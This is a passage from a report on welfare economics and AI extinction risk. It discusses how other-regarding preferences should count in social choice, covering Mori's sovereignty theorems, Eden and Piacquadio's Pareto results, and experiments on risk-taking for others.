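Manski (2025) thinks, in *What is the general Welfare?*, that economists should stop assuming people are selfish. He quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey describing the standard practice of ignoring altruism and jealousy, for much the same reason that Dworkin gives. Manski would rather build social welfare functions from the preferences people actually have, including those about how society distributes opportunities. He accepts that some people want more inequality or want to discriminate against certain groups, and his general framework can include those preferences too. A regulator who used it without restriction would therefore count the embittered neighbour's malice.

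In the version he works out, a person's utility is the sum of two parts. The first is self-centred and depends on what that person chooses, and the second depends on the distribution of opportunities. Society maximises the average of the first part plus the average of the second. The second part doesn't cancel out, because it concerns the options other people have and not how well off they consider themselves.

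Manski shows why we can learn so little about people's concern for others from their ordinary behaviour. In a large population, no single person's choice noticeably changes the overall distribution. A rational person with utility of this form therefore chooses as a selfish person would, however much she cares about equality, but she might choose very differently if she were setting policy for everyone. Many estimates of the value of a statistical life come from the extra wages that workers accept for dangerous jobs, and those choices likewise reveal little about workers' concern for other people's safety. Similarly, when someone pays for an AI product, we learn what it is worth to her but almost nothing about the risk she would want society to run.

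Manski also gives an example of how much harm these preferences can do. A planner can offer a new option, such as a treatment, to at most a certain share of the population. People dislike unequal access, most of all when half the population has the option. Suppose access is worth an average of 1 unit to those who get it, and unequal access lowers everyone's welfare by 4φ(1 − φ) units, where φ is the share with access. If the planner can reach at most half the population, offering the option to that half brings an average benefit of 0.5 across society and a loss of 1 from inequality, so the best policy is to offer it to nobody. With these numbers, the option is worth offering only if more than three quarters of the population can have it.

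If the treatment is Ann's cure, she dies because other people would be upset that not everyone could have it. A defender of the exclusion rules could reasonably cite this as the kind of outcome the rules are meant to prevent. Manski could answer that a society that cares that much about equality should be free to make sacrifices for it, but in this case Ann loses far more than anyone else.

Manski says nobody yet has the data on people's preferences that his approach requires. He thinks surveys that present people with hypothetical choices are the most promising way to get it. He suggests that until the data is available, economists work out the best policy under each of several assumptions about what people want.

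## Two theorems on counting other-regarding preferences under risk

Harsanyi and Dworkin asked which preferences deserve to count. Some recent work instead specifies when society should defer to its members, then derives how society must treat their concern for each other. In one such result, Mori starts from personal freedom and concludes that society must leave other-regarding preferences out of its ranking, except when it sets the weights. In another, *The Ethical Mirror* (Eden and Piacquadio 2025) starts from the Pareto condition and concludes instead that society must follow those preferences closely.

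### Individual sovereignty

Governments make people save for retirement and restrict gambling, drugs and risky investments. A common objection is that the choices these policies restrict affect only the person who makes them. Mori turns the objection into a condition called individual sovereignty. If two options differ only in one person's prospects, society must rank them as that person does.

Suppose an experimental drug could cure Ann or kill her, and nobody else would take it. She would accept a 90% risk of death, so society must prefer that she gets the drug at any risk up to 90%, even if her whole town would rather she didn't. The condition protects her attitude to risk as well as her goals. In Mori's example, a car passenger and the government both want the passenger to avoid injury, but a seat belt law may impose more caution than the passenger wants.

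The theorem assumes that society's ranking of gambles meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that each person's utility splits into a part for their own outcome and a part for everyone else's. Society then satisfies individual sovereignty if and only if it ranks gambles by the expected value of

W = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is only the self-regarding part of the first person's utility, and every weight is positive. Ben's 20 units of concern for his daughter do not count, nor do Carl's 10 for machine successors or the embittered neighbour's 3. This is the strictest exclusion rule, but it now follows from a principle about freedom and needs no argument about double counting.

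Sovereignty applies directly only to choices that affect one person, so it is surprising that it implies the formula, which covers choices that affect everyone. The proof has three steps.

1. Take two gambles that give Ben the same chances and give everyone else the same chances, but differ in how his fate is correlated with theirs. Ben is indifferent because his utility splits, so by sovereignty society is indifferent too. Society's utility must therefore also split into a part for Ben and a part for everyone else, and the same goes for each other person.
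2. Now move from one outcome to another by changing one person at a time. To get from a world where Ann, Ben and Carl are dead to one where they are alive, revive Ann, then Ben, then Carl. Since society's utility splits, reviving Ben adds the same amount whether or not Ann is alive, and the whole difference is the sum of three separate amounts.
3. Society must rank any gamble on Ben's outcome alone as Ben does. Utilities are unique apart from their zero and unit, so the numbers society uses for Ben must be his own self-regarding utilities times some positive factor. That factor is his weight.

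The second step uses possible worlds in which some people live while others die. A shared-fate risk rules out such worlds, and Mori has a separate result for cases where some outcomes are impossible.

A similar principle can lead to counting all of a person's preferences, including those about other people. Mori compares sovereignty with a 1998 condition from Edi Karni and John Weymark, who imagine an observer with an equal chance of becoming each member of society. When two prospects differ only in the lottery the observer would face as Ben, the observer must rank them as Ben does. In Karni and Weymark's condition, that lottery is over whole states of society, so Ben ranks it using all his preferences, including his fear for his daughter. Under sovereignty, Ben has authority only over what happens to him, so that fear doesn't count.

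### Extinction as no worse than scattered deaths

In Mori's formula, W depends only on each person's own chances, so a society that accepts sovereignty must be indifferent, as Jones's planner is, between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of the population.

If everybody thinks extinction is worse because it would also end humanity, they would all choose the scattered deaths, but society would still have to be indifferent between the two. Nobody here is meddling in anyone's private choices, since they may fully respect each other's attitudes to death and regard the end of humanity as a further loss.

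This seems a serious objection to using sovereignty for decisions about AI. Sovereignty is attractive because it stops a town from vetoing Ann's medicine, but that is no reason to ignore what everyone thinks about human extinction. A defender could add future generations to the sum, though sovereignty provides no method for doing so.

Mori recognises that the theorem can be read either way. Someone who already wants to exclude other-regarding preferences can appeal to sovereignty as a principle for doing so, while someone who wants to include them can treat the theorem as an argument against such a strong form of liberalism.

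### Letting concern for others set the weights

The theorem does not determine the weights, so if society consisted of Ann, Ben and Carl, any threshold between Ben's 20% and Ann's 90% would be compatible with it. Mori proposes basing the weights on how people already compare one another's interests, for instance when they choose between charities or support a policy that helps some people more than others.

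His second theorem assumes that everyone cares at least slightly about everyone else, and values each person's outcomes as that person does. He illustrates it with three people, here called Dana, Erik and Fatima, whose self-regarding utilities are a, b and c. Dana's full utility is a + b + c, Erik's is a + b + c/8, and Fatima's is a + b/8 + c.

| Whose view | Weight on Dana | Weight on Erik | Weight on Fatima |
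|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Erik | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Fatima | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Society's weight on each person is the geometric mean of the three weights above it. For Erik that is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 1/8, which is a half. Society therefore maximises a + b/2 + c/2.

Taking an ordinary average of people's comparisons can give contradictory results. Suppose Dana thinks a unit for Erik is worth as much as a unit for Fatima, Erik thinks it is worth eight times as much, and Fatima thinks it is worth an eighth as much. These ratios average about 3, so Erik would count about three times as much as Fatima. But if we compare Fatima with Erik instead, the ratios are 1, 1/8 and 8, which also average about 3, so Fatima would count about three times as much as Erik. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, so the two would count equally.

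Mori derives the rule from three conditions, for societies of at least three people. First, if everyone has the same preferences, society must share them. Second, it must not matter who holds which preferences. Third, when only some people's prospects are at stake, society should consider only how its members feel about those people, which he calls independence of outside concerns. Society's rate between Dana and Erik then depends only on how each member compares the two. That rate, multiplied by society's rate between Erik and Fatima, must also equal its rate between Dana and Fatima. The geometric mean is the only way of combining the members' rates that always satisfies this requirement and meets the other conditions.

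As we saw earlier, society could count Ben's concern for his daughter but hold his total at 10 units. This resembles relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's utilities to fit the same range. Relative utilitarianism violates independence of outside concerns. As Ben comes to care more about his daughter, his other utilities shrink, so society gives less weight to his own gain relative to Ann's, even if nobody has changed their mind about how the two gains compare.

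### Overruling a unanimous public

Suppose an AI project would make Dana lose 11 units and Erik and Fatima gain 10 each. Dana cares about the other two as much as herself, so by her count she comes out 9 ahead. Erik counts Dana's loss and his own gain in full and an eighth of Fatima's gain, which leaves him 0.25 ahead. Fatima's sum is the same, so all three want the project. Society rejects it because it counts Dana's loss in full but only half of each gain, and −11 + 5 + 5 is −1.

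Mori gives the three-person case to show that his weighting rule violates the Pareto condition, but sovereignty doesn't cause the violation. If society added up the three full utilities, it would maximise 3a + 2⅛b + 2⅛c. This is also a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities with positive weights, so it satisfies sovereignty, and society would approve the project. When people value each other's outcomes the way those others do, society can satisfy both sovereignty and the Pareto condition.

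Adding up has its own drawback, because the result depends on the arbitrary unit of each person's scale. If we multiply all of Erik's figures by ten, his low opinion of Fatima's interests dominates the sum. With the geometric mean, all three of society's weights grow by the same factor, so their ratios don't change.

Mori's main worry about the rule is prejudice. If people give less weight to others because of their race, gender or class, so will society, and someone with many friends or a large family may count for more than someone without. He suggests this is a reason to have courts and a constitution that respond less directly to public opinion than a legislature does.

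The geometric mean limits the effect of a few people's favouritism, though. Suppose 990 of 1,000 onlookers care equally about Sarah and the friendless man from Dworkin's drug case, while ten friends care a thousand times as much about Sarah. Adding up their concern would give Sarah eleven times the man's weight, but the geometric mean gives her only 7% more. The geometric mean protects much less against widespread contempt. If 900 of the 1,000 gave a minority a tenth of the usual weight, society would give that minority about an eighth of the usual weight.

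A more basic problem is that the rule rewards selfishness in small groups. Suppose Ben and Carl cared about all three people equally, while Ann gave each man a billionth of the weight she gave herself. The cube root of a billionth is a thousandth, so society would count Ann's interests a thousand times as heavily as either man's. If she gave the men no weight, society would ignore their interests entirely. Mori's assumption that everyone cares about everyone rules out a weight of zero, but it also rules out Ann as the report first described her. It also excludes Carl and the embittered neighbour, who would gain from other people's deaths, and Ben, who values his daughter's survival but not the benefits she would get from AI. The first theorem still applies to all of them, since it requires only that their utilities split.

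### A society that mirrors its members' views

The economists Eden and Piacquadio ask whether people's ethical views are evidence about what is ethical. In their model, as Mori describes it, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, which depends on their own consumption, and an other-regarding part, which depends on everyone's consumption. Society must rank one outcome above another if it gives someone more utility and nobody less. Eden and Piacquadio show that people's other-regarding utilities then determine society's ranking almost entirely.

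A lottery illustrates how concern for strangers can outweigh self-interest. Suppose a government will pick two of eight billion people at random and set their incomes. It can give both of them $50,000, or give one $25,000 and the other $100,000. Each person has a one in four billion chance of being picked. If they care about a stranger's income even a billionth as much as their own, their concern for the two strangers outweighs their self-interest by eight to one. Which option they prefer therefore depends mostly on what they think of inequality between strangers.

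If everyone prefers equal incomes in this lottery, the Pareto condition requires society to prefer them too. If society also treats everyone alike, it doesn't matter which two people are picked, so society must prefer equality between any particular two. This puts a lower limit on society's aversion to inequality. There is also an upper limit. If everyone would rather see incomes of $45,000 and $100,000 than $50,000 each, society can't be so averse to inequality that it chooses the equal incomes. Eden and Piacquadio find that people's aversion to inequality among strangers puts tight bounds on society's.

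Eden has also tried to derive the right degree of aversion from principles instead of people's views about inequality. According to the University of Zurich's *How much inequality should a society tolerate?*, an account of her inaugural lecture, she and Luis Mota Freitas combine the Pareto condition with the principle that everyone's well-being counts equally. They find that society should prefer incomes of 50 each to incomes of 25 and 100. On Jones's scale this means a γ above 1, because log utility ranks the two distributions equally (50 × 50 = 25 × 100). Eden acknowledges that the approach can't yet handle questions such as climate change, where it is unclear whether future generations and the unborn count. It is also unclear whether they count when the risk is extinction.

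*The Ethical Mirror* is about income, but similar reasoning applies to risks to life. In the earlier calculation where the joint threshold fell from 55% to 12%, weak concern for strangers' survival also outweighed self-interest by eight to one. A society that obeys the Pareto condition will be more cautious if people are more cautious with strangers' lives than with their own, and more reckless if they are more reckless.

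Eden and Piacquadio also conclude that if people are paternalistic about the choices of others, society must be as well, which they present as a new rationale for paternalism. Suppose each of 1,000 cyclists would lose 1 unit by wearing a helmet but gain a hundredth of a unit from every other cyclist who wore one. If a law made them all wear helmets, each would lose 1 unit and gain almost 10. They all want the law, although none of them wants to wear a helmet. Under sovereignty, society would have to oppose the law.

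Harsanyi could resist this argument with his distinction between personal and moral preferences. If people's views about inequality are moral preferences, the Pareto condition doesn't apply to them, and society needn't copy them. This matters if a whole population is wrong about how much risk is acceptable for strangers, because a society that treats those views as preferences will make the same mistake.

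### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that respect for personal choice can conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose two sisters, Ines and Ruth, are each offered an experimental drug. Each would gain 1 unit from taking it but count it as a loss of 2 if her sister took it, because she thinks the risk is too great for someone she loves.

Whether Ruth alone or both sisters take the drug affects only Ines's prospects, and Ines would rather take it. A society that respects her choice must prefer that both take it. Whether Ruth alone or neither sister takes it affects only Ruth's prospects, and she would rather take it, so society must prefer that she does. Society therefore prefers both sisters taking the drug to neither taking it. But if both take it, each sister gains 1 and loses 2, so each would prefer that neither did. The Pareto condition requires society to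 agree with them, which makes its ranking circular.

Sen's own condition, which he called Liberalism, was weaker than sovereignty because it gave each person the final say over only one pair of options. Mori reports that Sen proved even this condition can't be combined with the Pareto condition if the aggregator must work for any preferences people might have. Some later authors avoided the paradox by restricting which preferences people can have. Mori gives up the Pareto condition instead, and notes that many have found it less compelling when people care about what happens to others.

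### What a planner of AI risk would have to give up

A planner who adopts sovereignty has a clear reason to ignore Carl's wish for machine successors and the neighbour's malice. But she must also ignore parents' fears for their children, except perhaps when setting weights, and must treat extinction as no worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths. She may have to take a gamble that every member of the public opposes.

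A planner who adopts the Pareto condition can count parents' fears and give extinction the special importance people think it has. But she can't reliably protect anyone's private choices from other people's opinions, and she must follow the public even when it is unanimous because of hatred, as in the feud between two communities. Her threshold may depend mainly on how much risk people think strangers should run, which might differ greatly from what those strangers would accept for themselves.

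Each theorem starts from a principle about a rare kind of choice and uses consistency to extend it to every other choice. So a planner can't avoid the conclusion by pointing out that no real decision about AI is unanimous, or that none affects only one person. She would have to limit the principle itself, for example by respecting unanimity only when it doesn't rest on hostility, or by respecting sovereignty only over medicine, work and other parts of life that people can choose separately.

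The second of these limits seems reasonable for AI. The best examples of sovereignty are private decisions such as wearing a seat belt, and building a technology that could kill everyone isn't a private decision. A society could leave Ann free to take a dangerous drug and still count Ben's fear for his daughter when it decides how fast to build AI. The formula would no longer follow, because sovereignty over only some choices doesn't imply that society's utility is a sum of self-regarding parts. The society would also have to overrule unanimous preferences about the private choices it protected.

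### When people disagree about the danger

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mori extends his first theorem to people who disagree about them, and finds that sovereignty leads to a contradiction unless he restricts it. We can adapt his example to a choice between two AI safety programmes, with three theories about how AI might fail.

| Which theory is true | Dana's probability | Erik's probability | First programme protects | Second programme protects |
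|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 50% | 25% | both | neither |
| Theory B | 25% | 25% | Dana only | Erik only |
| Theory C | 25% | 50% | neither | both |

Dana thinks Erik has a 50% chance of protection under either programme, while her own chance is 75% under the first and 25% under the second. She believes only her own prospects are at stake, so she thinks society should defer to her and choose the first. Erik thinks Dana's chance is 50% either way, while his own is 25% under the first programme and 75% under the second. He concludes that society should defer to him and choose the second, but it can't defer to both of them.

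Mori therefore requires deference only for gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on, such as a draw of lots. If at least one person cares about their own outcome, it follows that society's utility is again a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities, and that its probability for any event is a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, with weights that add up to one.

If Dana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Erik puts it at 5%, equal weights give society a probability of 12.5%. But Mori's conditions also allow negative weights, as long as no event ends up with a negative probability. Weights of 1.5 for Dana and −0.5 for Erik would give 27.5%, higher than either person's estimate. A planner would need a further principle to keep society's estimate within the range of individual estimates.

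The theorem lets a planner give all the weight to people who have studied the danger, but it rules out departing from a unanimous estimate. If every member of society put the risk at 5%, society would have to use 5% too, even if their reasons were poor.

People disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so restricted sovereignty never directly requires society to follow Ben's vote on whether to go ahead. Society instead uses gambles with agreed odds to learn how Ben values his own life, and combines that with its own estimate of the danger. It can then reject a project that everyone supports. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only members of society and care only about themselves. Ann thinks catastrophe is 80% likely and would accept a risk of up to 90%, while Ben thinks it is 10% likely and would accept up to 20%. Both want to go ahead. If society gives Ann's estimate two thirds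 of the weight, its own probability is about 57%, which is above their joint threshold of 55%, so society refuses. This is easier to defend than overruling Dana, Erik and Fatima, who agreed about the facts. Ann and Ben can't both be right about the danger, and if Ann is right, Ben would not want to go ahead.

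## Measuring self-regarding tolerance when everyone shares one fate

Any rule that excludes people's concern for others requires a regulator to know what each person would personally gain and lose. The examples so far have supplied those figures. A real regulator would have to infer them from what people choose or say, but people's responses to a gamble in which everyone lives or dies together reveal very little about those figures.

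### Three people and three houses

Mori illustrates the difficulty with three people, here called Hana, Igor and Jun, who must each get one of three houses, A, B and C. Hana's choices show that her utility is 2 when she gets A, 1 when she gets B and 0 when she gets C. She may simply like A best, but another explanation fits just as well. In the last two columns below, the first number is her utility from her own house and the second is her utility from the others' houses.

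| Hana's house | Houses left for the others | Her total utility | If she cares only about her own house | If she also cares about the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 2 | 2 + 0 | 0 + 2 |
| B | A and C | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| C | A and B | 0 | 0 + 0 | 2 − 2 |

In the last column, Hana would enjoy C most but takes A so that her friends can have B and C. Both explanations predict the same choice in every lottery over the houses, so we couldn't learn which is right from any number of these choices.

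Sovereignty applies only when two options differ in only one person's prospects, so it doesn't help here. Once Igor and Jun have their houses, only one remains for Hana, so no two allocations differ for her alone. Society can therefore rank the allocations in any order without violating sovereignty, even an order that all three people reject.

### What a gamble on extinction reveals

Mori doesn't discuss extinction, but his argument seems to apply to it directly. Suppose there are three possible futures: nobody builds advanced AI, somebody builds it and it benefits everyone, or somebody builds it and it kills everyone. If we know what happens to everybody else, we also know what happens to Ben, just as we knew which house Hana would get.

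Ben, the parent with a 7% tolerance, thinks a catastrophe would be fourteen times as bad as success would be good. If his gain is 2 units, his loss is 28. The earlier example stipulated that 8 of the 28 were for himself and 20 for his daughter, but he would make the same choices with any of these divisions:

| Own gain | Gain through others | Own loss | Loss through others | Tolerance on own account |
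|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 7% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 26 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 16 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 | 40 | −12 | 5% |

In the last row, Ben is terrified of dying and would take some satisfaction in other people's deaths. Harsanyi's original rule would exclude that satisfaction but still count the love in the first row. A regulator who saw only Ben's choices among shared gambles couldn't tell the loving father from the malicious one, so the narrow rule is as hard to apply as the strict one.

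Fishburn's condition for splitting a person's utility doesn't rule out any of these rows, because it applies only to gambles that differ in how the person's fate is correlated with everyone else's. When everyone shares one fate, no two gambles differ in that way, so Ben meets the condition whatever he feels.

Sovereignty also no longer constrains society's choice, because no two options differ for Ben alone. A society could respect sovereignty and still prefer extinction to survival. A planner would need another principle, such as the Pareto condition, to rule that out.

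### Gambles that separate people's fates

If there were a fourth house, Hana could move into it while Igor and Jun stayed where they were, so her choice would reveal what she wants. Mori notes that allowing one house to stay empty would work equally well. For Ben, the equivalent is a possible future in which his fate differs from everyone else's. A regulator could describe several such futures and ask him for the highest risk he would accept in each.

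| The risk | The benefit | What Ben weighs | His answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| He alone dies | He alone gets what AI would give him | 2 against 8 | 20% |
| Everyone dies | Everyone benefits | 2 against 28 | 7% |
| Everyone dies except him | Everyone benefits | 2 against 20 | 9% |
| Everyone dies | Everyone benefits except him | 0 against 28 | 0% |

We can predict Ben's first answer from his last three. An answer of 7% means that everyone's death is about 14 times as bad for him as success is good. An answer of 9% means that everyone else's death is about 10 times as bad, so his own death must account for the other 4. He would accept no risk if he were left out of the benefits, so he values success only for what he gains himself. If we count only his own death and his own gain, his tolerance should therefore be 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. We can check this by asking him about a private risk.

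The check would identify the father from the earlier example who sees little point in outliving his children. He also loses 28 units if everyone dies, but he loses 25 if everyone else dies. His answers to the shared questions imply a 40% tolerance for risk to himself, but his answer about a private risk is 20%. From this mismatch, the regulator could tell that his utility doesn't split into a part for himself and a part for others.

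Private risks are the easiest to study, since patients face them whenever they consider dangerous surgery or an experimental drug. But they are rarely as private as the table assumes. If Ben died in surgery, his daughter would grow up without a father. Suppose her bereavement adds 6 units to his loss. His tolerance for the operation would then be 2/16, or 12.5%, and a regulator who treated that figure as purely self-regarding would overestimate his fear for himself. Extinction would leave nobody bereaved, so this part of his caution wouldn't apply to it.

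The timing of a catastrophe can also give people different fates. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe several catastrophes that would come long after AI systems had taken over the most important decisions. Side effects of rapid growth might build up unnoticed, or the AI might stop working once people depended on it to stay alive. Ann, who is old and ill, would already be dead by then and lose nothing herself, while Ben's daughter might lose most of her life. Researchers could therefore survey people about an early catastrophe and a late one, and measure how much older people's answers change.

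The list of possible futures also affects what sovereignty requires of society. Under Mori's main theorem, extinction is no worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths, because the proof moves from survival to extinction one person at a time. Suppose instead that a catastrophe could kill either everybody or at most a tenth of humanity. Mori proves that when a gap like this separates groups of outcomes, society can favour a whole group without violating sovereignty. By the same reasoning, it could attach an extra penalty to extinction. Two options that differ only in Ben's prospects always carry the same probability of extinction, so the penalty never affects a choice that belongs to him.

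A planner could then accept sovereignty and still give extinction special importance, which answers the most serious objection to using the theorem for AI. But she would have to treat every catastrophe in between as impossible. That assumption is hard to defend because a disaster that kills most people could leave almost any number of survivors.

### When the two parts don't add up

Many people think extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths. Suppose Ben's 28 units consist of 8 for his own death, 15 for his daughter's, and 5 for the end of humanity itself. If he thinks humanity ends only when the last person dies, his own survival is worth 8 units while others live and 13 when everybody else is dead. This violates Fishburn's condition, so the 5 units don't belong to either his own part or the part for others. His tolerance on his own account could be 20%, if his survival is valued at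 8 units, or 13%, if it is valued at 13.

The violation disappears if Ben thinks a single survivor couldn't save humanity. He then counts the 5 units as lost whenever everyone else dies, whether or not he survives, so they fit into the part for others. The belief that extinction is especially bad therefore makes the split fail only for someone who thinks their own survival could prevent extinction.

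Ordinary concern about inequality may be a more common reason for the split to fail. Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, paired 158 participants anonymously in an online experiment run from a university in Lima. Each participant divided a budget between two assets, and a coin flip decided which one paid out. They could get the same amount either way or gamble on the cheaper asset. In one version, the partner always received the same payment as the participant. In the other, the partner received what the participant would have got had the coin landed the other way.

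Each person's own chances were the same in both versions, so anyone who met Fishburn's condition would have made the same choices in both, however much they cared about their partner. But participants chose the safe option 51% more often when their luck was reversed. At the highest returns, though, almost one in five took the greatest possible risk in either version.

If people feel the same way about survival, they would accept more risk when everyone lives or dies together than when some could die and others survive. That would be a reason not to infer their tolerance for extinction risk from their tolerance for risks that kill only some people. But the experiment used small sums of money, and participants could not lose anything they already had.

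Feldman and López Vargas also asked participants to divide the probability between two unequal outcomes, such as 85 units for themselves and 5 for their partner, or the reverse. Someone who maximises expected utility gives all the probability to whichever outcome they prefer. About 50–60% of participants consistently gave some chance to both. Their choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition on mixing gambles, so no set of utilities can describe them.

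In a gamble on extinction, everyone has the same chance and gets the same result, so it raises no concerns about unequal chances or unequal outcomes. But a regulator can't use people's answers about that gamble to separate their concern for themselves from their concern for others. The gambles that can separate the two treat people unequally, so many people's answers would partly reflect their dislike of inequality.

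### Whether tolerance of a private risk carries over

Even if a regulator found that Ben would accept a 20% risk of dying when no one else was at risk, the same risk of extinction might be too high. Growiec and Prettner argue that people may be more willing to risk their own deaths than humanity should be to risk extinction, because a population can replace individuals who die only if some of its members survive. They cite the economists Robson and Samuelson, who argued in 2010 that evolution should make people more averse to shared risks than to independent ones of the same size.

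Suppose each member of a lineage has a 90% chance of leaving three surviving children and a 10% chance of dying childless (counting one parent per child). If the risks are independent, about a tenth of each generation dies childless, but the lineage still grows 2.7-fold per generation. If each generation instead faces a 10% chance that a single event kills everyone in it before they have children, each individual's risk is the same, but the lineage has only a 12% chance of surviving for 20 generations. A cautious lineage whose members always leave two surviving children would grow more slowly than the one with independent risks but would probably outlast the one with shared risks.

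The argument makes it plausible that people would be more cautious about shared dangers, but it doesn't show that they are. Participants in the Lima experiment preferred shared luck, which suggests the opposite, but they stood to lose only a bonus, which is hardly comparable to losing their entire family line.

If Ben has this extra caution, a regulator would struggle to classify it. His chance of dying is the same, so it isn't concern for his own survival, and it needn't be concern for anyone in particular. Growiec and Prettner suggest that any extra weight society puts on extinction would add to their planner's discount rate. This seems a poor description of caution, because a higher discount rate also lowers the value placed on the future that extinction would destroy.

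Growiec and Prettner's model has a related difficulty. Like Jones, they use one coefficient for how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises, and they choose its main values to match estimates of individual risk aversion. The same coefficient describes how much people want to even out their consumption over time, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious how that wish relates to people's prudence about existential risk. Jones's results for different coefficients showed that the choice of value matters a great deal.

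They also think that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people's public appearances and careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. The worry about who decides is reasonable, but the inference from careers has the same weakness. Someone who has repeatedly staked a fortune on new companies has shown that they are willing to risk losing money, often including other people's, but we can't tell from this what chance of extinction they would accept.

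### Experiments on choosing risks for other people

Psychologists and economists have often tested whether people take more or less risk for others than for themselves. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. It included only studies in which people actually chose on someone else's behalf, not ones that asked for advice or predictions.

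Overall, they found no difference in risk-taking between choices for others and choices for oneself. The average Hedges' g, which measures this difference in standard deviations, was 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.11), with positive values meaning more risk for others. But this average combines effects in opposite directions.

| Type of decision | Effect sizes | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
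|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 54 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Medical | 15 | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.11 |
| Personal relationships | 9 | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.82 |

People urge a friend to ask somebody out when they would hesitate to do so themselves, but they make more cautious medical choices for a friend than for themselves. The medical result seems the most relevant to AI, because it concerns health and sometimes life. The effect is small. If people's tolerances had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations would be less than 3 points.

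Batteux and colleagues also looked at how studies framed the choice. When the choice was about losses, people took less risk for others than for themselves (g = −0.26). When it offered a gain with some possibility of loss, the researchers found no clear difference. The AI gamble could fit either description, depending on whether a survey begins with the cures or the deaths.

Their conclusion that people take less medical risk for someone close to them than for a stranger is weaker. It rests on the finding that only choices for close others differed statistically significantly from choices for oneself. But the estimated difference was slightly larger for strangers, at −0.32 compared with −0.26, and it fell short of significance because only four results concerned strangers. The data therefore don't show that people are more careful with close others than with strangers.

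The studies also differ from a decision about AI in important ways. The medical and relationship choices were hypothetical, and almost all the financial ones involved small sums. None of the medical studies asked people to choose for a group. Some doctors may have been cautious to protect themselves from lawsuits. The typical study compares a risk to oneself with a risk to somebody else, while a person who accepts an AI gamble faces the danger along with everyone else.

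Smaller studies suggest that people become less emotional about risk when it falls on strangers. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* reports that cautious participants took more risk for a stranger than for themselves, while those who liked risk took less, and that neither group changed when choosing for a friend. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, found that people were less cautious with strangers' gains than with their own, and less willing to gamble with strangers' losses. If this pattern held for AI, people would differ less in how much risk they accept for strangers than in how much they accept for themselves.

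Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves when they learned the odds by experience, but not when they also read a description of the odds. Nobody can learn the odds of extinction by experience, so this extra caution might not appear in answers about AI.

### Choices that cost the chooser something

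In most of these experiments, participants lose nothing by choosing for another person, so a selfish participant has no reason to choose carefully. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, tried to fix this by asking participants how much of their own money another person's prospects were worth to them. They recruited 300 American adults in March 2025 and analysed the answers of 267.

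A participant first states which certain payment she finds as good as a lottery. The median participant was indifferent between $9 and a 50% chance of $18.50. The experimenters then multiply both amounts by 1.5 and offer them to a stranger, as a certain $13.50 or a 50% chance of $27.75. The participant states how much money for herself would be as good as each of these. If she values the stranger's certain payment at $5 and the stranger's lottery at $4, she is more cautious for the stranger than for herself, because she found her own original payment and lottery equally good.

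The results depended heavily on whether choices were costly. The figures below are for the lottery with a 50% chance, and those from the costly method exclude participants who would give up almost nothing for a stranger.

| Participant's attitude | Costly choices | Costless choices |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious for the other person | 45% | 27% |
| Equally cautious | 31% | 13% |
| More cautious for themselves | 24% | 60% |

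When choices were costly and the chance of winning was 80%, 39% of participants were more cautious for the other person and 28% were more cautious for themselves. Agranov and colleagues conclude that the usual costless method gives misleading results. They also fitted a utility function to each person's answers, which classified 81% of participants as more cautious for others. That is about twice the 39% found by comparing choices directly, so the size of the effect depends on the assumed shape of the utility function.

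The costly method may measure participants' desire to keep their money as well as their caution. Agranov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Christine Exley, who found that people use risk as an excuse to give less to charity. A participant who values a stranger's lottery at only $4 might be protecting the stranger from risk, or she might be using the risk as an excuse to keep her money. In the costless method, none of her own money is at stake, which could explain why the result reverses.

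About a fifth of the participants counted as selfish when the choices involved risk. They resemble Ann, and a question that required no sacrifice would not have distinguished them from people who care about others. Agranov and colleagues also found no systematic relationship between how cautious people were for themselves and how cautious they were for others. If the same is true of AI risk, knowing how much risk Ben would accept for himself would barely help us predict how much he would accept for a stranger.

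People can care about someone without caring about the risks that person faces. In *The effect of identifiability*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Ploner (2013) paired female students in Jena with female students in Trento and gave each Jena student a prospect that would pay both women. Each woman's payment was either a certain €6.75 or a lottery with the same average. The Jena student then named the lowest price at which she would sell the prospect, knowing that her partner would get nothing if she sold it. Most participants took account of their partner's expected payment, but the only risk they responded to was their own. Showing them a silent video of their partner made no difference, even when they were also given her name and hobbies.

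A group vote is closer than an individual choice to a social decision about AI. According to Agranov and colleagues, an experiment by Harrison and colleagues compared individual choices with group votes. The groups chose more cautiously than individuals only when the voters knew each other's attitudes to risk. This suggests that the public might accept less AI risk if people knew how much risk others would refuse, though the experiment was about money.

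### What a survey would have to ask

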